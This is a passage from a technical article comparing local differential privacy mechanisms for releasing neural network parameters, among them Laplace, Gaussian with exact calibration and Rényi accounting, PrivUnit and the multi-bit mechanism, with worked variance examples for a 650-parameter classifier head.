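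The multiplication by d makes the report unbiased. For parameter i, the report is d(xᵢ + L) with probability 1/d, where L is the noise, and zero otherwise, so its mean is xᵢ. Since L has variance 8r²/ε², the mean of the squared report is

(1/d) · d² · (xᵢ² + 8r²/ε²) = d(xᵢ² + 8r²/ε²).

Subtracting the squared mean, xᵢ², gives the variance:

8dr²/ε² + (d − 1)xᵢ² ≤ (8/ε² + 1)dr².

The variance now grows with d instead of d². At ε = 1 and r = 0.1, the typical error for the head falls from 184 to at most 7.6, and the number of clients needed to bring it down to r falls from 3.4 million to about 5,850. For ten parameters, the number of clients falls from 800 to 89. The (d − 1)xᵢ² term comes from leaving parameters out, and it does not shrink as ε grows. For weights at the edge of the range, sampling one parameter therefore gives a smaller error than reporting all of them only when ε is below √(8d),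 which is about 72 for the head.

With a larger budget, the client can report k parameters, each with ε/k, and multiply them by d/k. The same calculation gives a best k of about ε/2.83 for Laplace noise. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proposed this kind of sampling in *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy*, using their own noise mechanisms, for which they recommend k = ε/2.5, rounded down but at least one. They designed it for survey-like records and the gradients of linear models. The variance formula holds for any clipped numbers, including network weights, but their experiments do not show how a deep network behaves when given such averages.

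Sampling does nothing for a single recipient. The clinic that receives the hospital's head would get one noisy parameter and 649 zeros.

Repeated releases also reduce the benefit. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each user takes part in m training rounds and splits the privacy budget among them, every round needs a group m² times larger, so they have each user take part only once. *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that if users instead spend a full ε each time, a server that collects sampled attributes from them several times can re-identify individuals at values of ε common in industry.

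### Where Laplace noise fits

Laplace noise suits a release of very few parameters, such as a single calibration constant, because the scale grows so quickly with d.

The Laplace mechanism also suits sparse updates, in which only a few parameters change. The sender can limit the ℓ1 length of the whole update (the sum of its absolute values) to a public bound S instead of clipping each parameter. Two such updates differ by at most 2S, so b = 2S/ε for any d. Dwork and colleagues give the similar example of a histogram, where moving one person between bins changes two counts by one each, so the sensitivity is 2 regardless of the number of bins.

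Suppose an update changes five of the head's 650 parameters by up to 0.01 each, so that S = 0.05. At ε = 1 the noise scale is 0.1, compared with 13 if the sender clips each parameter to r = 0.01. The noise is still larger than the changes, but averaging over 200 clients reduces the typical error to 0.01, which would take 3.4 million clients with per-parameter clipping. The sender must add noise to all 650 parameters, because leaving the unchanged ones alone would show the recipient exactly which parameters training had changed.

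In the remaining case, δ must be zero, for example because the hospital's rules allow no chance of an unprotected release, so Gaussian noise can't be used. Reshetova and colleagues say pure LDP is often too strict for machine learning, and the table of errors above shows why.

### Staircase noise and bounded outputs

Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, found that noise with a staircase-shaped density is more accurate than Laplace noise under a pure guarantee, and is the best choice for a single number of sensitivity Δ that can lie anywhere on the real line. The density is flat from −γΔ to γΔ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, then falls by a factor of e^ε at the start of each further step of width Δ. Changing the private number by at most Δ changes the density at any output by at most one step, so the probability ratio never exceeds e^ε.

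The best γ depends on the measure of error. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) points out that the value that minimises the average absolute error differs from the one that minimises the variance. For the latter, Takakura (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy*, gives the variance in closed form. With q = e^(−ε), it is

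Δ² · [ (q(1 + q)/2)^(2/3) + q ] / (1 − q)².

Wang and colleagues note that the optimality result does not apply to clipped parameters, because clipping bounds their range. Their Piecewise Mechanism uses this bound to draw the output from a finite interval, with a higher density near the true value. Its worst-case variance is lower than that of Laplace noise at every ε. The table compares the three mechanisms for one parameter clipped to radius r, so Δ = 2r.

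| Budget for this parameter | Laplace variance | Staircase variance | Largest Piecewise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 8r² | 7.7r² | 5.2r² |
| ε = 4 | 0.50r² | 0.26r² | 0.24r² |
| ε = 10 | 0.080r² | 0.0034r² | 0.0091r² |

Geng and Viswanath report that at ε = 10, Laplace noise has about 23 times the variance of staircase noise. About 99.8% of staircase draws then lie within 0.03Δ of zero, but the rest can land at any greater distance, including beyond Δ.

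These gains depend on the budget for each parameter, not on the total. If the head's 650 parameters share ε = 1, staircase noise reduces the variance by less than one part in a million. Reaching the 23-fold gain on all of them would require a total ε of 6,500. The Piecewise Mechanism still reduces the variance by about a third at tiny budgets, but that is too little to make a release with an error of 184 useful. Rinberg and colleagues add that machine learning does not use staircase noise because nobody has optimised it for long sequences of releases.

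### TLDP and the claim of d times less error

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy for Tensors in Distributed Computing Systems*, claim to remove the noise scale's dependence on d. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as the weights of a layer. Their algorithm, TLDP, leaves each entry unchanged with probability p and otherwise adds Laplace noise of scale b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the width of one entry's range. Plain Laplace noise needs scale dΔ/ε, so they calculate that TLDP's expected error is about d times smaller at the same ε.

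The privacy proof has two gaps. Yuan and colleagues bound the probability ratio by e^ε only after assuming that at least one entry stays unchanged. If none does, their own expression gives e^(dε). Their formula for the probability of keeping an entry is

p = e^(−(d − 1)ε) / (2b + e^(−(d − 1)ε)),

which for the head at ε = 1 is below 10⁻²⁸⁰. In practice every entry receives noise, and the guarantee for the head is ε = 650.

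The other gap is that the recipient gets the exact values of the unchanged entries, which a sender with different values would have had zero probability of producing. Dwork and colleagues had already pointed out that such an output makes the probability ratio infinite. For a single parameter with r = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives p = 0.71, so TLDP would send the true value 71% of the time. A weighted version leaves sensitive entries unchanged less often, but closes neither gap.

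Unlike most work on these mechanisms, Yuan and colleagues tested model parameters. Three simulated users trained copies of a network and sent their noisy weights to a server for averaging after each epoch. The methods could be compared only when ε exceeded 100, where TLDP reached an F1-score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 80% on film reviews, against about 40% for Laplace and Gaussian noise. But the baselines had enough noise to protect the whole tensor, while TLDP had only enough to protect each entry separately, so the experiment compared different levels of privacy. To get a true ε = 1 for the head, a sender using TLDP would have to set its ε to 1/650 and stop leaving entries unchanged, which turns TLDP back into the plain Laplace mechanism.

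## The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent draw from a normal distribution N(0, σ²) to each parameter, with σ set by the ℓ2 sensitivity Δ₂.

### The classical rule and where it stops

Most papers set the noise with the classical rule,

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root is 4.84, so a release at ε = 1 needs σ = 4.84Δ₂. The theorem behind the rule, as given by Balle and Wang (2018) in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, covers only ε between 0 and 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that for any fixed δ the rule fails once ε is large enough, and lists many papers that applied it where it fails. It also notes that Apple and Google chose ε above 1 for local privacy, so this mistake is especially likely in local releases. Li and colleagues keep the restriction when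 they quote the rule. Rinberg and colleagues state the rule for every positive ε, though their experiments use a numerical method instead.

The failure comes from the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of how much likelier the output z is under the true vector x than under another vector x′. For normal noise it equals

(‖z − x′‖² − ‖z − x‖²) / 2σ².

Only the noise along the line from x to x′ affects the privacy loss, so for a given distance between them the number of parameters doesn't matter. The loss is normally distributed, and for two vectors at the maximum distance it has mean Δ₂²/2σ² and standard deviation Δ₂/σ. With the classical σ at δ = 10⁻⁵, the mean is ε²/46.9. When ε is above about 47, this mean exceeds ε, the limit that the classical rule is supposed to enforce.

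### Exact calibration

Balle and Wang replaced the rule with a condition that holds exactly when the release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most t. The first term is the probability that the loss reaches ε when the sender holds x. The second is e^ε times the probability of such an output when the sender holds x′. The definition of LDP allows for the second term, but the classical proof omits it and so requires more noise than necessary when ε is small.

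No closed formula gives σ, but the left-hand side falls steadily as σ rises, so a short program can find σ by doubling it until the condition holds, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer. Balle and Wang rearrange the expression to avoid rounding errors where the first argument changes sign, and their binary search is accurate to 10⁻¹². At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the answer is σ = 3.73Δ₂, and the two terms are about 0.000161 and 0.000151, which differ by δ.

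The table compares the two calibrations at δ = 10⁻⁵, with σ in multiples of Δ₂.

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | δ that the classical σ really gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 31 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.59 |

At ε = 1, the classical rule is safe but adds noise with 1.7 times the necessary variance. The classical and exact values of σ are equal at about ε = 8.4, above which the classical σ is too small. At ε = 50, the lowest value in Wei and colleagues' federated experiments, the classical σ gives a δ of 0.59, which is no meaningful guarantee. Exact calibration takes negligible computation and is correct at every ε, so there is no reason to use the classical rule. Recent work on local privacy uses exact calibration, including *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility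 under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026).

### What δ means for one client

The definition of LDP allows a procedure that sends the raw parameters with probability δ, but failures are much less severe with Gaussian noise. With σ = 3.73Δ₂, the privacy loss exceeds 1 in about 16 of every 100,000 releases, but it exceeds 2 only about once in 10¹³. When the loss exceeds 1, the odds therefore nearly always shift by slightly more than a factor of e.

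Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that a single Gaussian release satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. For example, the same noise gives (0.5, 0.004), (1, 10⁻⁵) and (2, 4 × 10⁻¹⁵). So an ε for a Gaussian release means little without its δ, and two papers that both report ε = 1 may use very different amounts of noise.

In central differential privacy, people often set δ from the number of records in the dataset, following the usual advice to keep it far below 1/n. Under client-level protection, each client's single input is its whole parameter vector, so n is the number of clients. If a hospital with 1,200 scans set δ = 1/1,200, or about 0.0008, that would be a large allowance for exposing the whole vector at once.

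Shuffled reports need a smaller δ. If an intermediary shuffles the reports of n clients before the server sees them, the result also has a central privacy guarantee, whose parameters Raskhodnikova and colleagues give as roughly ε/√n and nδ. With 10,000 clients, a local δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes a central δ of 0.1, which is far too weak, while a local δ of 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1, this smaller local δ raises σ only from 3.73Δ₂ to 5.5Δ₂, so it is also practical for a client whose report is not shuffled.

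### Long, dense vectors

For the 650-parameter head from the earlier examples, clipped to r = 0.1, the ℓ2 sensitivity is 5.10. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise gives a typical error of 19 in each parameter, compared with 184 for Laplace noise on the whole vector. The ratio of Laplace error to Gaussian error grows as √d. At this ε and δ, Gaussian noise has the lower variance for seven or more parameters, and for 100,000 parameters its typical error is about 120 times smaller.

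An aggregator would need about 36,000 clients to bring the head's error down to r with Gaussian noise, against 3.4 million with Laplace noise. But if each client reports only one parameter with Laplace noise, about 5,850 clients are enough, and δ stays at zero. The plain Gaussian mechanism is therefore not the most efficient choice for averaging at a small ε. However, it gives a usable value for every parameter in every report, which matters to a recipient who has only one report.

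For that recipient, the advantage over Laplace noise is smaller than a factor of √d. The typical error for the head falls below r at about ε = 1,520 with Gaussian noise and 1,840 with Laplace noise. Balle and Wang prove that σ is at least about Δ₂/√(2ε) at the values of δ used in practice, so at large ε Gaussian noise shrinks more slowly than Laplace noise, whose scale falls as 1/ε. Under per-parameter clipping, Laplace noise becomes more accurate than Gaussian noise at around ε = 4d.

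Length clipping suits Gaussian noise because the noise scale σ then doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d. With C = 1, the sensitivity is 2 and σ is 7.46 at ε = 1, whether the vector has 650 parameters or a billion. The noise still grows relative to the signal as d increases, because its total length is about σ√d while the clipped vector's length is at most C.

The vector should also be dense. The sparse update from the last section changed five parameters by 0.01 each, so its ℓ2 length is 0.022. If we clip to that length, Gaussian noise has a typical error of 0.17 at ε = 1, slightly worse than the 0.14 of Laplace noise scaled to the ℓ1 length.

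### Thin tails

When the noise is small enough for a model to work, much of the damage comes from the largest draws. If Laplace and Gaussian noise both have a standard deviation of 0.141, the largest of 650 draws averages about 0.7 in magnitude for Laplace noise and about 0.47 for Gaussian noise. For 100,000 draws, the averages are about 1.2 and 0.64.

In a network with 10,000 normalisation scales, all near 1, about one Laplace release in five would reverse the sign of at least one scale. With Gaussian noise, the chance is below one in 100 million. For the 650-parameter head, the Gaussian release also has a smaller ε at this standard deviation, about 800 instead of 1,300.

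### Removing noise after the release

Because the recipient knows σ, it can calculate how much to shrink the noisy values towards zero. If the true parameters are roughly normal around zero with standard deviation w, the best factor to multiply the noisy values by is w²/(w² + σ²). For weights with w = 0.05 and noise with σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.2 and the typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.045. Guessing zero for every weight would give an error of 0.05, so most of the improvement comes from discounting noisy values that contain little information about the weights.

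Balle and Wang recommend the James–Stein estimator when w is unknown. It multiplies the noisy vector y by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖y‖², which in effect estimates w from the length of y. In their test on averages of synthetic vectors, the estimator was the most accurate method in high dimensions.

Shrinking a released head can cut its squared error fivefold but, like length clipping, does not change any of its predictions. Shrinking is more useful for a released update, where it moves the model back towards the public starting weights.

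### Budgets over 50 rounds

Federated training repeats the release every round, and adding up the privacy budgets greatly overstates the total privacy loss for Gaussian noise. Fifty rounds at (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁵) add up to ε = 50 and δ = 0.0005. The advanced composition theorem gives a worse bound here, about ε = 120, because it helps only when each release has a small ε.

Mironov's alternative, Rényi differential privacy, limits an average of the probability ratio instead of its largest value. For an order α above 1, and densities p and p′ of the release under x and x′, the Rényi divergence is

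D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(p(z)/p′(z))^α],

where z comes from the release under x′. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) derives its value for normal noise in a few lines. The logarithm of p/p′ is a straight-line function of z, so the average is that of an exponential of a normal draw, which has a known formula. It comes to exp(α(α − 1)Δ₂²/2σ²), and taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves

D_α = αΔ₂²/2σ².

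Costs at the same α simply add, even when later releases depend on earlier ones. At the end, the sender converts the total R back to an ordinary guarantee. *DPSUR* (2023) uses the formula

ε = R + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1),

which holds for every α, so the sender picks the α that gives the smallest ε. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of this conversion and of Mironov's simpler one.

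For 50 rounds with σ = 3.73Δ₂ and a total δ of 10⁻⁵, the calculation runs as follows:

1. One round costs α/(2 × 3.73²) = 0.0359α.
2. Fifty rounds cost 1.80α.
3. The best order is about α = 3.4. The three parts of the conversion are then 6.11, −0.35 and 4.29, which makes ε about 10.05.

The total is a fifth of what simple addition gives, with a δ 50 times smaller. When every release uses Gaussian noise, the sender can get a slightly tighter bound. Fifty releases at noise σ have the same privacy loss as one release at σ/√50, which here is 0.53Δ₂. Balle and Wang's condition then gives ε = 9.4.

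The same relation gives the noise needed for a planned number of rounds. A total of (1, 10⁻⁵) over 50 rounds requires a noise standard deviation of 3.73 × √50 = 26.4 times Δ₂ in each round. Dividing ε and δ equally among the rounds, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ for each, would require 181 times Δ₂. A client that joins only 10 of the 50 rounds incurs the privacy loss of those 10 rounds.

Privacy losses from blocks of the same model combine in the same way, and each block can have its own clipping length and noise. The total loss at order α is α/2 times the sum of (Δ₂/σ)² over the blocks. Suppose a client sends a head with σ at 10 times its sensitivity and a backbone with σ at 20 times its sensitivity. The sum is 0.0125 per round, equivalent to one release with σ at 8.9 times its sensitivity. Fifty such rounds give about ε = 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

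### Is the bell curve the best shape?

Rinberg and colleagues tested this with the generalised Gaussian family, whose shape parameter β is 1 for Laplace noise and 2 for Gaussian noise. A larger β makes the tails thinner but requires a larger σ for the same guarantee. No simple formula links σ to (ε, δ) for most values of β, so they extended a numerical accountant, a program that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss over many releases.

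Gaussian noise did at least as well as the other noise shapes for training networks with noisy gradients. The same was true for PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, lets them vote on labels for public data, and adds noise to the vote counts. Varying the shape parameter β from 1 to 4 had only a weak effect on PATE's accuracy.

These experiments protect one record in the central model of differential privacy, so they provide little direct evidence about a client that adds noise to its finished parameters. But a calculation also favours Gaussian noise when two vectors differ slightly in many parameters. The total privacy loss is then a sum of many small losses and depends largely on the variance of the noise. At equal variance, the average loss is about twice as large with Laplace noise as with Gaussian noise, so Laplace noise needs about 1.4 times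 the standard deviation to match it.

The factor of 1.4 also shows that most of the gain on long vectors comes from the privacy accounting rather than the shape of the noise. Laplace noise is nearly ten times worse on the head because the sender requires δ = 0 and adds up every parameter's worst-case privacy loss. Much of that gap would close if the sender kept Laplace noise but accepted a positive δ and used Rényi accounting.

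### PrivUnit: a pure guarantee for bounded length

A sender can also keep δ at zero without scaling noise to the ℓ1 sensitivity, if it stops adding independent noise to each parameter. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues split a vector into its direction and length and randomise each separately. The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the two parts.

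Their mechanism for the direction, PrivUnit, treats the true direction v as a point on a sphere and divides the sphere into a cap around v and the remainder. It reports a random point from the cap with probability p, and otherwise a random point from the remainder. At ε = 1 the best choice in high dimensions is a cap that covers about 34.5% of the sphere, with p = 0.59. Points in the cap are then e times as likely as points outside it, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. Changing v only moves the cap, so the likelihood of any output changes by at most a factor of e, and δ is zero.

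Finally, the client divides by a constant m, which makes the report unbiased but much longer than the true vector. For the 650-parameter head at ε = 1, it is about 64 times as long. To report the vector's length, the client rounds it at random to one of a few levels, applies randomised response over the levels and corrects the bias.

Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, proved that PrivUnit with the best p and cap has the smallest worst-case error of any unbiased pure procedure for averaging unit vectors when each client reports once. Its total squared error approaches 0.614d/ε for large ε and much larger d. Balle and Wang's lower limit on σ implies an error of at least about 2d/ε for Gaussian noise on the same vectors, more than three times as much. At ε = 1, the error is about 6.3d for PrivUnit and 55.7d for Gaussian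 noise, so PrivUnit needs roughly a ninth as many clients for the same error. The comparison leaves out the privacy budget for the vector's length and assumes that only the length is bounded. A mechanism that also exploits a narrow range for each parameter can do better.

Sampling from a cap in a million dimensions takes some care, so Asi and colleagues also give PrivUnitG, which uses normal draws instead:

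1. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. Draw the component along v from N(0, 1/d), restricted to values above a threshold on heads and below it on tails.
3. Add fresh normal noise in all the directions perpendicular to v.
4. Divide by a constant to remove the bias.

Its error approaches PrivUnit's as the dimension d grows, and its best settings do not depend on d. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) notes that the server only has to add up the reports.

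Bhowmick and colleagues tested PrivUnit on model updates, so their results are more relevant to parameter releases than the many tests on data features. In a simulated logistic regression with d = 500 parameters and 100,000 data points, the model was essentially no better than guessing unless ε was at least d/8, about 62. They then trained two image classifiers, one with 3.3 million parameters on MNIST and one with 1.1 million on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each report used an ε of 50 to 500 for the update's direction on MNIST and 100 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10, plus ε = 10 for its length. Accuracy was close to that of training without privacy when the direction budget was large, but substantially lower when it was small.

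A large ε can still protect a client's data from an attacker who knows little about it. If the attacker could reconstruct the data by guesswork with probability p₀, an ε-LDP release raises that probability to at most e^ε · p₀. For a detailed image, p₀ may be so small that reconstruction remains unlikely even when ε is large. Gaussian noise cannot give this protection for every possible output, because its guarantee allows rare exceptions. The protection also depends on how little the attacker knows. An attacker trying to decide which of two known models a hospital trained starts with p₀ = 0.5, so the bound already exceeds 1 at ε = 0.7 and is useless.

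## The multi-bit mechanism that reports a few sampled parameters

The multi-bit mechanism sends one randomised bit for each of a few sampled parameters, whereas the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms send a noisy copy of every parameter.

### One bit for one number

The two-valued report that Sun and colleagues use for network weights generalises a method of Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright. It applies to a number x that the client has clipped to the interval from c − r to c + r. With

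κ = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

the client reports c + κr with probability ½ + (x − c)/(2κr), and c − κr otherwise. At ε = 1, κ is 2.16. For a range from −0.1 to 0.1, a weight of 0.05 therefore becomes 0.216 with probability 0.616 and −0.216 with probability 0.384, and the average of these is 0.05.

The privacy guarantee holds with δ = 0. Whatever x is, each of the two values has a probability between 1/(e^ε + 1) and e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so changing x changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

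Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, simplified the method for gathering app-usage statistics, and Microsoft deployed it on millions of Windows devices. Each device sends a 0 or a 1, and the server does the scaling. They prove that the average of n reports lies within

2κr · √(ln(2/β)/(2n))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − β. For 10,000 clients at ε = 1 and r = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.006 at least 95% of the time.

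Private averaging is much easier when the values have a fixed range. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright show in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) that, for ε up to 1, the squared error of the best private average of n clients' values then falls as 1/(nε²). When only the variance is bounded, it falls as 1/√(nε²), so a hundred times as many clients reduce the error only tenfold.

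Reporting a single bit also causes error that a larger privacy budget cannot remove. As ε grows, κ approaches 1 and the report approaches one end of the range, so the error for a weight at the centre approaches r.

### The encoder and the rectifier

A client with d parameters could report one bit per parameter, with a privacy budget of ε/d for each bit. For the 650-parameter head at ε = 1, an aggregator would then need about 1.7 million clients to bring the typical error down to r.

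*Collecting and Analyzing Data from Smart Device Users with Local Differential Privacy* (2016) avoids most of this communication with a scheme called Harmony, in which each user sends one bit about one randomly chosen attribute. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020), Harmony's error is of the same order as when users send a value for every attribute. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez generalised the scheme to sample m attributes per user.

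The client's part, the encoder, runs as follows:

1. Draw m of the d positions at random, with every set of m equally likely.
2. At each drawn position i, report 1 with probability ½ + (xᵢ − c)/(2κr) and −1 otherwise, where κ now uses the budget ε/m, so κ = (e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1).
3. Report 0 at all other positions.

The server's part, the rectifier, turns each reported symbol sᵢ into an estimate of the parameter:

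x′ᵢ = c + (d/m) · κr · sᵢ.

A zero becomes c, the centre of the range. The factor d/m makes up for the positions that the client left out.

To check the privacy guarantee, suppose the server receives a particular string of symbols. The non-zero symbols reveal which m positions the client drew, but the client draws them without looking at its parameters, so that set is equally likely for every private vector. Given the set, the m bits are independent, and changing the private vector changes the probability of each by a factor of at most e^(ε/m). The probability of the whole string therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The d positions are not independent, since exactly m of them are non-zero. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez multiply over them as if they were, but fixing the drawn set first gives the same bound.

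The estimate is unbiased. Its squared distance from c is (d/m)²κ²r² with probability m/d and zero otherwise, which averages (d/m)κ²r². Subtracting the square of the mean distance gives the variance:

Var(x′ᵢ) = (d/m) · r² · ((e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1))² − (xᵢ − c)².

The last term is at most r², so it hardly matters when d is large.

At ε = 1 with m = 1, the variance is about 4.68dr², or 3,040r² for the head. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright's method for vectors does worse, although it sends a value for every parameter. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the client rounds each parameter at random to one end of its range. It then usually sends a random string of plus and minus signs that agrees with the rounded vector in at least half the positions, and otherwise one that disagrees in at least half. For the head at ε = 1, the client scales the signs to ±71r, and the variance is about 5,090r².

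### How many positions to sample

Sampling more positions reduces the factor d/m but leaves less budget for each bit. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez minimise the variance at the centre of the range, where it is largest. Writing z = ε/m for the budget per bit, that variance is

(dr²/ε) · z · ((e^z + 1)/(e^z − 1))².

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = sinh(z)/2, where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and the solution is z ≈ 2.18. Below that, the bits are too noisy. Above it, κ is already close to 1, and extra budget barely improves a report that can only name one end of the range. The rule is therefore

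m* = max(1, min(d, ⌊ε/2.18⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* rounds the constant to 2.2.

The rule gives m = 1 at ε = 1 and m = 3 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, each bit has a budget of 2.67, κ is 1.15 and the variance is about 0.44dr². The typical error for the head would then fall to r with about 286 clients, compared with 3,040 at ε = 1.

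Rounding down is not always best. At ε = 8, sampling four positions instead of three gives a variance of 0.43dr², a trivial improvement. But at ε = 4, the rule gives m = 1 and a variance of 1.08dr², while m = 2 gives 0.86dr². Two positions are better than one from ε ≈ 3.1, although the rule doesn't give m = 2 until ε = 4.36. A client should calculate the variance for the whole numbers on either side of ε/2.18 and use the one with the lower variance.

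### A range for each parameter

The multi-bit mechanism needs no ℓ1 or ℓ2 sensitivity. Its proof assumes only that each parameter lies in a known interval, and the intervals can differ between parameters. A bias with a range ten times as wide as the weights' has ten times the error, but it doesn't increase the error of the weights. Sun and colleagues use this to give each layer its own centre and radius.

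The multi-bit mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy, so the client has no δ to choose. It also avoids the approximation of drawing continuous noise on a computer, because each position has only three possible outputs.

The disadvantage is that the mechanism gains no accuracy when the vector is short. The head's total length is about 1.27, half the maximum that a range of ±0.1 allows. To average such heads to a typical error of 0.1 at ε = 1, PrivUnit would need about 1,020 clients, ignoring the privacy budget it uses on the length, while the multi-bit mechanism needs three times as many.

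The multi-bit mechanism does even worse on sparse updates. For the five-weight update from the Laplace section, it needs 3,040 clients with r = 0.01, compared with 200 for Laplace noise scaled to the ℓ1 length, because its error depends on the range of all 650 weights, whether or not they changed.

### What one release contains

For the head at ε = 1, a single client's rectified release has 649 zeros and one value of 141 or −141. The weight that produced that value is between −0.1 and 0.1. At ε = 8, the release has 647 zeros and three nonzero values, each 24.9 or −24.9.

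If a clinic installed the ε = 1 head, one class's score would be 141 or −141 times a single feature, and every other score would be zero. If that weight is positive, the model picks the class whenever the feature is positive. If the one reported parameter is a bias, the model picks its class for every patient when the bias is positive and for none when it is negative.

The clinic could improve its estimate only slightly by using its knowledge of the mechanism. If it thinks a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, one bit at ε = 1 moves its best guess from 0 to 0.015 or −0.015. It learns nothing about the other 649 parameters.

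Raising ε does not make the single release accurate. The rule samples all 650 positions once ε reaches about 1,420, and every weight then comes out as 0.125 or −0.125. Even with an unlimited budget, each weight would become 0.1 or −0.1, and guessing zero would give a smaller typical error for any weight within 0.071 of zero. Despite its name, the multi-bit mechanism sends at most one bit about each parameter, so sending several binary digits of the same parameter requires a different scheme.

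The release is small, which helps when there are many clients. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez allow two bits per position, or 1,300 bits for the head, compared with 20,800 for 32-bit numbers. At ε = 1 the client could instead send the position and the sign in 11 bits. If the client and server derive the position from shared random numbers, as Ding and colleagues do in a related scheme for histograms, the client needs to send only the sign, which takes one bit.

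### Averaging over clients

With 3,040 clients at ε = 1, each weight in the head receives fewer than five reports on average, and about six weights receive none. With 10,000 clients, each weight receives about 15 reports and the typical error is 0.055, still slightly more than the typical size of the weights. With a million clients, the typical error falls to 0.0055.

Some growth in the error with d is unavoidable. Duchi and colleagues proved in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) that, for vectors of bounded length and ε up to 1, local privacy multiplies the squared error of an average by a factor of order d/ε².

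The aggregator can still remove one source of error by averaging only the reports it received for each weight, which is post-processing. The rectifier uses the expected number of reports per weight, nm/d, rather than the actual number. If a weight of 0.1 happens to receive 20% more reports than expected, its estimate is about 20% too large. If the clients hold similar values, averaging only the received reports changes the variance from about (d/m)κ²r² to about (d/m)(κ²r² − (xᵢ − c)²). At ε = 8, the variance for a weight at the end of its range falls from 0.44dr² to 0.11dr².

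Like Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, Ding and colleagues limit the privacy loss from repeated reports by storing the randomised answers. Each device first rounds its value at random, so that small changes rarely alter the answer, and reuses the stored answer while the rounded value stays the same. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse violates differential privacy, because a changed answer reveals that the value changed. In federated training, nearly all of a client's weights change in every round, so stored answers protect the client mainly when it has to send the same model twice.

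### The piecewise and hybrid mechanisms

Wang and colleagues' Piecewise Mechanism can take the place of the single bit. For a parameter clipped to the range from −r to r, its output lies between −Cr and Cr, where

C = (e^(ε/2) + 1)/(e^(ε/2) − 1).

This interval contains a window of width (C − 1)r that always includes the true value. The client draws its report uniformly from the window with probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), and otherwise uniformly from the rest of the interval. The density inside the window is e^ε times the density outside it. Changing the parameter only moves the window, so the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

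When ε = 8 and m = 3, each sampled parameter gets a budget of 2.67. At that budget, the window is 0.72r wide and 79% of reports fall inside it, while a one-bit report is always 1.15r or −1.15r.

The variance of a piecewise report is smallest at the centre of the range and largest at the ends, and the variance of a one-bit report follows the opposite pattern. For ε above 0.61, the Hybrid Mechanism chooses between the two at random, using the piecewise report with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2). At this probability the two patterns cancel, so the variance is the same everywhere in the range. At smaller ε, the mechanism always uses the one-bit report.

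Baek, Kim and Chung (2025), in *Certifiably Optimal Mechanisms for Numerical Data under Local Differential Privacy*, calculated the smallest worst-case variance that an unbiased report of one bounded number can have under pure LDP. The table compares the three mechanisms with that limit, in multiples of r².

| Budget for one parameter | Smallest possible | One-bit | Piecewise | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
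| 0.1 | 400 | 401 | 533 | 401 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 4.68 | 5.22 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The one-bit mechanism's worst-case variance is close to the minimum at small budgets but four times the minimum at a budget of 3. The multi-bit rule gives each sampled parameter a budget of at least 2.18 whenever the total budget is that large, so at larger totals it uses the one-bit report at budgets where its variance is high.

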